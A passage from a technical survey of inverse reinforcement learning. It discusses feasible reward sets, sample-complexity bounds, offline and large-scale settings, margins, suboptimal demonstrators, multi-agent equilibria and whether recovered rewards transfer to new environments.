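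More data would correct this mistake, but the amount needed depends on how similar the buses are. If both in fact reach the park half the time, her choice is compatible with every state-only reward. The estimated frequencies will almost never be exactly equal, so the estimated set will keep excluding about half of these rewards however many trips the researcher records. Metelli and colleagues give similar counterexamples for rewards that must be the same at every step and for rewards under which every other action is worse by a fixed margin. In the last case, the estimated set can be empty. A smaller reward class leaves fewer unknowns but can make the feasible set much harder to estimate.

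### What the whole set costs

For unrestricted rewards, Metelli and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of samples of order

H³ nk (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

in the worst case, even with a simulator and a known expert policy. Uniform sampling achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

The additional factor of n comes from covering the whole set. For one V fixed in advance, the researcher only has to estimate the average of V over the next states, which is a single number. To cover every feasible reward, the researcher has to estimate the probabilities of all n next states accurately, because the estimate must also work for whichever V is most sensitive to its errors.

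The proof of the lower bound constructs environments in which this is unavoidable. An action may shift probability slightly towards some next states and away from others. The number of possible patterns of shifts grows exponentially with n, and each pattern changes which rewards are feasible. Distinguishing the patterns takes a number of samples proportional to n. The log(1/δ) term comes from the simpler problem of finding the one action that is slightly more likely than the others to reach a good state.

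For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound with its constants is about 7 million samples and the upper bound is about 3 trillion. The two bounds grow in the same way, but they are too far apart for a researcher to use them to decide how many samples to collect.

Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the explicit formula as a reward mapping and estimate that mapping. It turns each pair of V and ζ into a reward, and its possible outputs make up the feasible set. The true and estimated mappings can then be compared on the same pair. If they are close on every pair, each reward in either set is close to the reward that the same pair gives in the other set, so there is no need to search for the nearest one.

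### Exploring without a simulator

Simulators that can be queried about any state are rare outside computer models. Lindner and colleagues (2022) study a setting where every episode starts in the same state and the researcher has to reach a state to learn about it. In their illustration, an expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may still prefer the treasure if the path to it is nearly impassable, and the researcher can find out whether it is only by trying it.

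AceIRL tracks how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step. The simpler version treats this uncertainty as a reward and explores with the policy that collects the most of it. It needs on the order of H⁵ R_max² nk/ε² samples, the same as the bound for uniform sampling with a simulator. The full version also predicts how much the uncertainty will fall during the next batch of episodes, and it ignores policies that are very unlikely to be optimal.

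In the experiments, methods with equal bounds sometimes needed different numbers of samples. In an environment with four paths, one of which leads to a goal, the full version needed about 10,800 samples to reach the 40% standard. Random exploration needed 17,800, the simpler version 24,200, and uniform sampling with a simulator 1,900. In small random environments, all the methods needed between 21 and 27 samples.

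The H⁵ bound has no additional factor of n, although Lindner and colleagues state their criterion for every reward in the set. Metelli and colleagues (2023) explain that this bound, like the one from 2021, compares the sets only through a reference pair of rewards. They add that the reward AceIRL recovers may be arbitrarily large.

### Fixed data sets

Often the researcher can't explore and has only a record of past behaviour. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) assume two data sets, one from the expert and one from another policy that takes at least the expert's actions in every state the expert visits. Outside the states and actions in this record, the transition probabilities remain unknown even with infinitely many trajectories. In general, the feasible set depends on these probabilities, so the researcher cannot learn it.

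Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that can be learned. The smaller contains the rewards that are feasible in every environment consistent with the data, and the larger contains those feasible in at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable subset or superset of it is tighter.

In the two-state example, suppose that γ is 0.5 and that the data show only an expert who starts in state 2 and stays there. Let q be the reward for staying in state 2, x the reward for switching out of it, and m the larger of the two rewards available in state 1. The data don't show where switching leads. If it leads back to state 2, the expert's choice is optimal only if x ≤ q. If it leads to state 1, where the agent might be able to collect m forever, the condition is x + m ≤ 2q. A reward is certain to be feasible if it meets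 both conditions and possibly feasible if it meets at least one.

| Reward | q | x | m | x ≤ q | x + m ≤ 2q | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers state 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | certainly feasible |
| Prefers state 1 | 0 | −3 | 4 | yes | no | possibly feasible |
| Pays only for switching out of state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | not feasible |

The reward that is higher in state 1 is feasible in the actual environment. But the data are also consistent with an environment where an agent with this reward could lose 3 once to leave state 2 and then receive 4 at every step.

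These sets use the definition that requires optimality only from the starting state. Lazzati and colleagues call the older definition, which requires it in every state, an unrealistic target unless the data cover the whole space. In the example, the data show neither what the expert would do in state 1 nor where the actions there lead. A reward is certain to be feasible only if both actions in state 1 are equally good wherever they lead. This forces the two states to have the same value and both actions in state 1 to have reward q. Only x can differ from q, and it can only be lower. The subset shrinks to almost constant rewards and no longer includes even the reward that makes state 2 better.

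With the newer definition, the number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on the accuracy ε. The expert is deterministic, so the researcher only has to see each state that it visits once. For a state that turns up in 1% of trajectories, about 460 trajectories give a 99% chance of this. The data from the other policy have to determine the transition probabilities, which takes a number of trajectories of order

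H³ Z log(1/δ) (w + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

plus enough to see every combination of state, action and step that this policy can reach. Z is the number of such combinations, and w is the largest number of states that the policy can reach at any one step. The error ε gives more weight to combinations that the policy visits often, and Lazzati and colleagues divide it by the size of the larger reward, so that they need no limit on rewards.

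Checking whether a given reward belongs to either set takes time of order Hn²k, even though each set involves infinitely many possible environments. The researcher computes the highest and lowest values each action could have, given the data.

With finite data, the estimate of the smaller set may contain rewards that are not feasible. A more cautious version, PIRLO, also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. With high probability, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them, but PIRLO needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Zhao and colleagues are also cautious with fixed data, but they keep the older definition. Lazzati and colleagues object that the resulting rewards make the expert nearly optimal only if the data come from a policy close enough to the expert's. It should always be possible to name a reward that makes the expert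 exactly optimal, such as one that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others.

### Large state spaces

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) starts from the observation that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set can handle very large state spaces, such as those a driver or helicopter pilot faces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that this structure does not make the feasible set efficiently learnable.

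Estimating the feasible set can require many observations even when the reward has only one unknown parameter and the transitions don't matter. Suppose an agent starts in one of a million places, all equally likely, and makes a single choice between left and right. Going left gives a reward of θ everywhere, where θ is between −1 and 1, and going right gives a reward of 0. If the expert goes left everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it goes right in one place and left in all the others, only θ = 0 is feasible. To tell these two cases apart, the researcher may have to observe the expert in most of the million places.

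A reward is either in the feasible set or not, so one rare choice by the expert counts as much as a common one. Lazzati and colleagues replace membership with reward compatibility, which measures how far the expert's expected total under a candidate reward falls short of the best possible total under that reward. A shortfall of zero means that the reward is feasible. In the example, an expert that goes right in one place has a shortfall of one millionth under θ = 1, so a small sample can show that the reward is very nearly compatible.

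The researcher then classifies a candidate reward as compatible if its shortfall is below a chosen threshold. Estimating the shortfall requires the expert's total reward, which is estimated from its trajectories, and the best achievable total, which requires a model of the environment accurate enough for planning with any reward. For linear MDPs, learning this model takes on the order of H⁵ d (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, regardless of the number of states. The rates are the same for suboptimal experts, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that the presence of suboptimal experts makes the feasible set statistically harder to estimate.

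The shortfall depends on the scale of the reward, so the choice of threshold has to take that scale into account. Suppose a bus passenger starts at home and always takes the red bus, and the candidate reward gives 1 for each day at home. Staying home would give her 10, but she gets 1, a shortfall of 9. If we divide the reward by 100, it expresses the same preference, but the shortfall is only 0.09, and a threshold of 0.1 would accept it. Shortfalls are therefore comparable only between rewards with the same range.

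The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. It shows how the amount of data needed grows, but not which method needs the least, because some bounds count single transitions while others count whole trajectories, and ε does not always measure the same error. In the last row, p_min is the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair appearing in the data at a given step.

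| Work | Setting | Target of estimation | Data access | Sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Discounted | One fixed reward from each set, for use in a known target environment | Simulator and expert, queried anywhere | γ² R_max² nk / ((1 − γ)² (1 − γ′)² ε²) |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | H steps | Reference rewards, for use in the same environment | Episodes from a starting state | H⁵ R_max² nk / ε² |
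| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | H steps | Whole feasible set | Simulator and expert, queried anywhere | H³ nk (n + log(1/δ)) / ε², also a lower bound |
| Lazzati and colleagues, 2024 | H steps | Tightest learnable subset and superset | Fixed data | H³ Z log(1/δ) (w + log(1/δ)) / ε², plus coverage |
| Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | H steps | Shortfall for any candidate reward | Exploration | H³ nk (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
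| Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | H steps, linear MDP | Shortfall for any candidate reward | Exploration | H⁵ d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues, 2025 | H steps | Robust versions of the shortfall | Fixed data | H⁴ log(1/δ) (n + log(1/δ)) / (p_min ε²) |

### Accuracy and size

In the last experiment of their 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues combined TRAVEL with four ways of choosing a reward from the estimated set, including picking one at random. On 200 random environments, performance improved with more samples even when the reward was picked at random, though more slowly than with the other three methods. They take this as proof that the feasible set shrinks.

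The true feasible set depends only on the environment and the expert's policy, so collecting more data doesn't change it. Once the researcher knows a deterministic expert's action in every state, the estimated set is a cone with as many dimensions as there are unknown rewards, whatever the estimated transition probabilities are. Better estimates of those probabilities bring the cone closer to the true one without reducing its dimension. Reward compatibility, which measures how far the expert's policy falls short of optimal under each reward, doesn't narrow the set either. More data make each shortfall more precise, but the rewards with a shortfall of zero are still the whole feasible set.

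## Assumptions that narrow the feasible set

A researcher who cannot observe the expert in several environments can still narrow the feasible set by making further assumptions about the reward or about how well other agents perform under it. The assumptions below rule out some combinations of reward values without reducing the number of unknowns.

### Bounds and normalization

Most papers on estimating the feasible set limit the size of rewards. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues used rewards between −1 and 1, while *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* uses rewards between 0 and 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

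These limits exclude very little, because any reward can be shifted and rescaled to satisfy them without changing the preferences it describes. In the two-state example, the agent that prefers state 1 has rewards of 1, 4, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to each and dividing the results by 14 gives 4/14, 7/14, 3/14 and 0, which satisfy all three limits and still describe an agent that prefers state 1.

A bound excludes more rewards if something else fixes the units, such as a known reward added to the unknown one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 in known units, the values of two policies differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so no untaken action can be worse than the chosen one by more than that. With γ = 0.5 the limit is 2, which rules out the version of the example where staying in state 1 is worth −1,000. A budget or a physical limit could justify such a bound. If the bound is too tight, it excludes the true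 reward, and the researcher won't notice because weaker versions of the same preferences remain in the set.

Amin and Singh's standard form fixes the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1, which leaves only one of the reward functions that differ from each other by shifting and positive scaling. Requiring only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also admits scaled-down versions, in which the differences between states can be tiny. The choice between the two matters for any assumption about the size of a loss.

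### Margins

A margin condition requires the expert's action to be better than every alternative by a set amount. In the three-state example, the expert always goes to state 3 and the reward depends only on the state. If rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and state 3's reward must exceed each of the others by at least 0.2, the condition excludes the constant rewards, as well as (0, x, 1) and (x, 0, 1) for x above 0.8. The rewards with x from 0 to 0.8 remain, including (0, 0.8, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1), which rank states 1 and 2 in opposite orders. Only the largest possible margin, 1, leaves a single reward, but requiring that margin selects a reward without providing evidence about it.

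If rewards can depend on the action, a margin restricts the losses ζ but not the values V. In the two-state example, the two agents have opposite preferences, but both lose exactly 1 by taking either action their policy doesn't choose, so no margin can distinguish them.

Assuming some margin is reasonable if the expert keeps making the same choice when conditions change slightly, since an indifferent agent would have no reason to. The size of the margin is harder to justify. For example, a required margin of 0.2 would exclude a true reward of (0, 0.9, 1), whose top two values differ by only 0.1.

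Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a margin for a different purpose. They consider state-only rewards whose absolute values add up to 1, and call a problem β-strictly separable if some such reward R satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ β

in every state, for every action a that the expert doesn't take there. This is Ng and Russell's condition with β > 0 in place of zero. The definition doesn't require the expert's own reward to have this margin, only that some reward does. It is therefore a property of the environment and the policy, and anyone who knows both can check it with a linear programme.

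Geometrically, each untaken action in each state gives a point in n-dimensional space, and each reward defines a plane through the origin. A reward fits if no points lie on the wrong side of its plane. Constant rewards always fit, which Komanduru and Honorio overlook, and sometimes no other reward does. If other rewards fit but each has some point on its plane, ties are unavoidable, and the slightest error in the estimated transition probabilities can leave only the constant rewards. Under strict separability, some plane has all the points on one side and none on the plane itself. Many planes then meet this condition, so many rewards fit.

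Their method returns the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values for which the left-hand side is at least 1 everywhere. Suppose that estimation errors change each entry of the matrix by at most e. The returned reward then has absolute values that add up to at most 1/(β − e), so the errors change the left-hand side by at most e/(β − e). If e is no more than β/2, this is at most 1, and the expert's policy is optimal for the returned reward in the true environment as well. The number of samples that guarantees this is of order

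n² log(nk/δ) / (αβ²)

for a fixed discount factor, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Since α can't exceed 1/n, the bound really grows at least as fast as n³.

The experiments used 30 random environments for each problem size. With 5 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032, the theorem guarantees a failure risk of at most 5% with at least 700 million samples. The method succeeded almost every time with on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples, about 8 million here. Ng and Russell's linear programme did much worse on the same data. A run counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal for the returned reward, even if that reward didn't resemble the expert's.

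Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. They construct environments that differ only slightly but require different rewards to make the same action optimal, so a small sample can't show which environment produced it. The bound is of order log n/(n²β²), or n log n when β is as large as the construction allows. With n = 100 states, the second version comes to about 47 samples, fewer than one per state. The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of about n⁴ even if we ignore α, so they give little guidance on how much data to collect. In simulations with 7 states and 7 actions, where the lower bound is about 370 samples, five methods all failed more than half the time near that number and improved only with many more samples.

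Both bounds grow as 1/β². In experiments with continuous states, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) also found that β strongly affects the number of samples needed.

### Other agents with known losses

A researcher may also observe agents that share the expert's reward but pursue it less well. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and a second agent in the two-state example always stays in state 1. Starting from state 1, the second agent collects 2r₁ and the expert collects r₁ + r₂, so the second agent loses r₂ − r₁. If the researcher knows that this loss is at most 1, then r₂ − r₁ is between 0 and 1. If the researcher knows that the loss is exactly 1, then r₂ − r₁ = 1, which determines the reward, including its scale, up to an additive constant.

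In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes to state 2 loses 9(r₃ − r₂) in total. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the assumptions leave the following values of x:

| Assumption, in addition to the expert's policy | (0, x, 1) | (x, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| State 3 is better by at least 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| The second agent loses at most 1.8 | 0.8 to 1 | none |
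| The second agent loses exactly 2.7 | 0.7 | none |

The upper limit on the loss shows that state 2 is nearly as good as state 3, which no one could infer from the expert's behaviour alone. This conclusion depends on how the rewards are scaled. If they only have to lie between 0 and 1, the researcher must also consider (0.18, 0, 0.2), which is (0.9, 0, 1) divided by 5. Under this reward, state 2 is the worst state and the second agent loses exactly 1.8.

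*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* uses a bound of this kind. It assumes one optimal expert and several imperfect ones, where expert i loses at most a known amount ξᵢ from any starting state. The paper finds that imperfect experts can significantly reduce the size of the feasible set, but the smaller set still contains a scaled-down copy of every reward that was feasible before. To exclude a preference, the researcher also has to know that the differences between rewards are not tiny.

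The constraint applies to the losses ζ. From each starting state, the expected discounted number of times that expert i takes each action the optimal expert avoids, multiplied by ζ for that action, must add up to at most ξᵢ. Starting in s itself gives

ζ(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ / πᵢ(a|s).

An imperfect expert therefore narrows the feasible set most when it behaves very differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well. It doesn't narrow the set at all if it copies the optimal expert or if ξᵢ is at least 1/(1 − γ).

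None of this restricts V. In the two-state example, an agent that stays in state 1 loses 2 under both of the opposite rewards, so a researcher who knows its exact loss still cannot tell which state the expert prefers. But exact losses can determine ζ if k − 1 imperfect agents together take every action the optimal expert avoids, and the researcher knows what each agent loses from every starting state. For the agent that takes action a in state s, ζ(s,a) is its loss from s minus γ times its expected loss from the next state. Only the n values in V then remain undetermined, as with an entropy bonus. It is hard to think of a case where a researcher would know so many exact losses without already knowing the reward.

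Upper limits are easier to obtain. The paper's example is racing drivers, who range from amateurs to professionals. A team might use lap times to judge how far a test driver falls short, but if drivers also care about crashing or wearing out their tyres, lap times don't measure the loss in reward. A limit that is too low excludes the true reward, and no data can reveal the mistake, because a constant reward satisfies every upper limit and so the feasible set is never empty.

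Lazzati and colleagues allow a known range for the loss, from L to U, which covers both an upper limit and an exact loss. A positive L excludes constant rewards. The expert need not be optimal, but if it isn't, the feasible set may not be convex. If the researcher sees only the agent that always goes to state 2, and knows that it loses exactly 2.7, the best state is 0.3 better than state 2, but the best state could be state 1 or state 3.

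Imperfect experts also have to be observed well enough to use their limits. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* proves that any method needs on the order of

nk(n + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

queries in the worst case, which is the cost of estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. A second lower bound, of order

q²n log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²),

comes from the imperfect experts. Here π_min is the smallest probability with which they take their actions, and q is the largest ξᵢ divided by π_min, which has to be below 1. Rare actions are expensive because their probability appears in the denominator of the limit on ζ. Uniform sampling matches the larger of the two bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when q is at most 1. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the second bound is larger only if π_min is below about 1 in 9,000, ignoring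 constants, so the additional cost will often be small.

### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. The researcher observes K demonstrators and sets an upper limit εₖ on demonstrator k's average loss per step. The feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. A linear programme can describe this set, as it can when the expert is optimal.

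The main assumption is that the declared limits don't exclude any reward the researcher hopes to recover, which means any reward under which some unobserved policy π* is optimal. The paper measures success by the gap, defined as the largest loss of π* under any reward still in the set.

A new demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/z, where z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. The proof uses a reward that is equal on all z pairs and zero everywhere else. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/z. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 10 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a limit below 0.02 guarantees that the set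 shrinks.

One theorem bounds the gap when a weighted mixture of the demonstrators is close to π*. For any such mixture, the gap is at most the weighted average of the demonstrators' limits plus the total absolute difference between the mixture's state-action occupancies and those of π*. This holds because, under any reward in the set, the mixture falls short of optimal by at most that average, and replacing it with π* changes the total reward by at most the difference in occupancies.

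Another theorem covers demonstrators that are individually poor but good at different things. The gap is at most δ if, under every reward for which π* loses more than δ, some demonstrator k does worse than π* by more than εₖ − δ. That demonstrator's total loss then exceeds its limit εₖ, which excludes the reward. The paper guarantees this condition through a comparison with a reward that makes π* optimal and brings the demonstrator's loss to within δ of its limit, so the declared limits have to be nearly tight. Finitely many demonstrators are enough when δ is positive, but a researcher who doesn't know π* can't check whether the condition holds.

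Scaling still causes the same difficulty, even though the rewards must now add up to 1. Suppose a demonstrator loses 0.4 per step under some reward, but its loss is limited to 0.1. Mixing one part of that reward with three parts of the constant reward reduces the loss to 0.1 without changing any preferences. If every limit is positive, the set therefore contains a weakened version of every preference, including those that rank π* last. The gap can be small because these versions have small differences, but a policy optimized for one of them would be just as bad as before.

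The paper offers two further constraints that narrow the feasible set. If the researcher knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a certain amount, the reward must give the better one at least that large an advantage. Suppose that, in the three-state example, going to state 2 loses at most 0.1 per step and beats going to state 1 by at least 0.2, ignoring the first step. State 2's reward is then at least two thirds of the way from state 1's to the best state's, whatever the scale of the rewards. This conclusion doesn't require observing an optimal agent.

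The other constraint requires a margin on state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits. This excludes rewards that favour behaviour for which there is no evidence. But if π* uses an action that none of the demonstrators tried, a large enough margin also excludes every reward under which π* is optimal.

The first experiment used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at some portals and ignored the rest. All limits were 0.1. From the feasible set, the method selected the reward with the largest difference between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy. The table shows how much π* would lose under the selected reward, averaged over 20 maps:

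| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kth knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The kth knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal. The improvement in the third row is more impressive because no demonstrator there knows more than one portal. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The selection rule tends to avoid such rewards, so the results depend on both the rule and the feasible set.

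In a second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems, with each solution made up of calls to five tools. Each demonstrator knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. With the feasible-set method, the model scored the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%. It treated the placeholders as good choices, whereas the feasible-set method also received a baseline solution made entirely of placeholders. This extra information probably explains part of the difference.

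The paper also proves that pooling demonstrations can make a maximum-entropy fit rank the worse of two actions higher. This happens when one demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and many others always take the worse one. The others don't affect the feasible set if their declared limits are so loose that they exclude nothing, but the researcher has to know which demonstrators to trust. If the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent measure of performance, because constant rewards satisfy even the tightest limits.

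### Several interacting agents

When several agents affect one another, the usual counterpart of optimality is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) describes the rewards compatible with such an equilibrium. Each agent's reward may depend on everyone's actions, but the equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent deviating alone.

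In their example, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare, and both choose the stag. This shows that neither would do better by switching to the hare alone. It doesn't show what a hunter gets when the other one goes for the hare. The stag may be the best choice whatever the other does, or each hunter may want to do the opposite of what the other does. With three agents and four actions each, every agent has 64 rewards in a single-state game, and the equilibrium leaves 60 of them completely unrestricted. (The explicit formula in the paper fixes these rewards instead of leaving them free, which contradicts the example.)

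A reward that fits may also have other equilibria with higher or lower values for each agent, whereas all optimal policies have the same value in the single-agent case. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge a recovered policy by the most that any agent could gain by deviating from it. Their sample bound grows with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 per state for five agents with four actions each.

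The equilibrium assumption is plausible when agents have interacted long enough to adjust to one another. If it is false, the inferred rewards can be misleading. For example, suppose two firms keep prices high because of a secret agreement. A researcher who models their prices as an equilibrium without that agreement would conclude that neither firm could gain by undercutting the other.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose entropy regularization as a remedy and state that it makes the equilibrium unique, but uniqueness requires a large enough weight λ on the entropy bonus. For example, if two players each get 2 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, there are three regularized equilibria whenever λ is below 1.

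## Acting on a reward that is only partly identified

A researcher who has narrowed the feasible set as far as the evidence allows may still have to use the remaining rewards, for example to choose a policy for a new environment. Rewards that explain the expert's behavior equally well can then lead to different policies, some of them bad.

### A feasible reward that fails in a new environment

In the two-state example, γ is 0.5 and the expert switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and the researcher recovers a different one:

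| Reward | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovered | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both rewards are feasible, and under both, each untaken action loses exactly 0.5. They differ only by potential shaping, with v(1) = 0 and v(2) = −2.

If the two actions in state 1 swap effects, "switch" keeps the agent there and "stay" takes it to state 2. The recovered reward is 1 for every "switch" in state 1. An agent that starts there and maximizes this reward chooses "switch" forever, for a value of 2, because moving to state 2 would give it 0. Under the true reward, remaining in state 1 is worth 0, while choosing "stay" once and then staying in state 2 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

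### How much of the reward transfer requires

The same failure can occur in almost any new environment. Let P′ and γ′ be the new transition probabilities and discount factor. A reward shaped for the old environment with a function v equals the original reward, plus a shaping term that fits the new environment, plus a remainder:

Σ (γ′P′(s′|s,a) − γP(s′|s,a)) v(s′).

The shaping term that fits the new environment does not affect the policy there, but the remainder acts as an added reward and can change it. In the example, the remainder adds 1 for "switch" in state 1 and subtracts 1 for "stay". Since v can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the true reward even if the transition probabilities change very little. If only the discount factor changes, the remainder is (γ′ − γ) times the expected v of the next state. It then acts as a bonus for reaching certain states and can change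 the policy whenever different actions lead to different states.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which makes transfer harder. In the old environment, only the average of r(s,a,s′) over the next states matters. If the transition probabilities for an action change at all, its rewards can be changed to give any new average while keeping the old one, so knowing every old average exactly is not enough to determine the new ones. Bounding the rewards limits this error. For example, if an action led to each of two states half the time and now leads to one of them 51% of the time, rewards between −1 and 1 that averaged zero before can average at most 0.02 now.

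Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for certain regularized experts, transfer requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Transfer here means that every recovered reward produces the same optimal behaviour in each target environment. The targets include all transition probabilities close to the original ones and all possible thresholds for the safety constraints. The theorem assumes that the expert is optimal for some reward in the class, that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and that the regularizer is strictly convex and becomes infinitely steep as the probability of any action approaches zero. They prove it by finding two environments, arbitrarily close to the original, such that only rewards that differ from the true one by a constant give the right behaviour in both.

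An expert without regularization doesn't meet the last two assumptions, so the theorem does not cover it. The same condition could not be necessary for such an expert either, since doubling a reward never changes which policies are exactly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also state a negative result that does not need these two assumptions. If the reward class is unrestricted and there is more than one state, the recovered rewards do not all transfer to the same set of targets. For an exactly optimal expert, this follows almost immediately, because the feasible set contains constant rewards. Excluding constant rewards would not help, because of the remainder term.

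### Why some targets demand less

These results concern large sets of targets. A researcher who has one particular target in mind, or only small changes, may need much less. Let m be the smallest loss from any untaken action under a given reward, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values in V. The expert's policy remains optimal under this reward if, for every state and action, the absolute changes in the transition probabilities add up to at most

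m(1 − γ)/(γD).

This holds because the changes shift each advantage by at most γD/(1 − γ) times their sum. For both rewards in the example, m is 0.5 and D is 1, so the limit on that sum is 0.5. Every action could lead to the wrong state up to a quarter of the time, and the expert's policy would still be optimal under both rewards. But the feasible set also contains rewards with a very small m or a very large D, so a guarantee for the whole set requires a lower limit on m and an upper limit on D.

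Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for regularized experts. A reward learned from one expert transfers under sufficiently small changes in the transition probabilities, but transfer under arbitrary changes requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. They allow a loss of ε instead of requiring exact transfer, because finite data can only yield a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal.

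In one of their examples, a nearly perfect fit is still badly misleading. One state is good and the other bad, and the agent's actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The negative of the true reward then explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, although the two environments satisfy Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. In a third environment, where an agent in the bad state can stay there or move to the good state permanently, using this reward loses about 4.81. (The formula in the paper places this choice in the good state, but the loss would then be only about 1.1.)

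### When all feasible rewards agree

Sometimes every feasible reward supports the same decision, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. To compare two policies x and y in a target environment, let D(s,a) now be the discounted number of times that x takes action a in state s, minus the same count for y. The value of x minus the value of y is then Σ r(s,a)D(s,a). If the researcher knows the expert's policy in every state, substituting the explicit form of the feasible set into this sum gives two conditions.

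For every state s, the V terms must cancel:

Σ D(s,a) = γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) D(s′,a′),

where P and γ belong to the environment in which the researcher observed the expert. In addition, D(s,a) must be zero or negative for every action the expert never takes. If both conditions hold, x is at least as good as y under every feasible reward, and if either fails, some feasible reward ranks y higher.

Two policies that start from the same state in the original environment always satisfy the first condition, so only the actions the expert doesn't take matter. In the two-state example, suppose one agent waits one step in state 1 before following the expert's policy, and another stays in state 1 forever. The first agent waits once, which the expert never does, and the second waits a discounted total of 2 times, so the first does at least as well under every feasible reward. A third agent goes to state 2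 but keeps switching between the states, returning from state 2 a discounted total of 2/3 times. Whether it does better than the first agent depends on the sizes of the two losses ζ, which the expert's behaviour does not reveal.

The expert's policy therefore also remains optimal if the starting state changes or an action the expert never takes becomes unavailable. In the transfer example, the first condition fails, so the feasible rewards lead to different optimal policies.

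A smaller reward class can remove such disagreement even if it does not identify the reward. In the transfer example, if the reward depends only on the state, every feasible reward makes state 2 at least as good as state 1, and moving to state 2 is optimal under all of them. In the three-state example, where the expert always goes to state 3, going to state 3 is still optimal under all compatible state-only rewards if state 1 closes. If state 3 closes, the optimal action depends on which of these rewards is the true one.

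### Choosing the reward with a large margin

When feasible rewards disagree, a common response is to choose one reward and plan with it. Ng and Russell's linear programme chooses a state-only reward R that maximizes

Σ min [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R](s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over the states and the minimum is over the actions the expert doesn't take in s. The expert's policy must be optimal, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies the method as inverse optimization, where one starts from a known solution and looks for an objective that explains it.

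The first sum favours rewards under which deviating from the expert's policy is costly, and the second favours small rewards. In the three-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the programme maximizes

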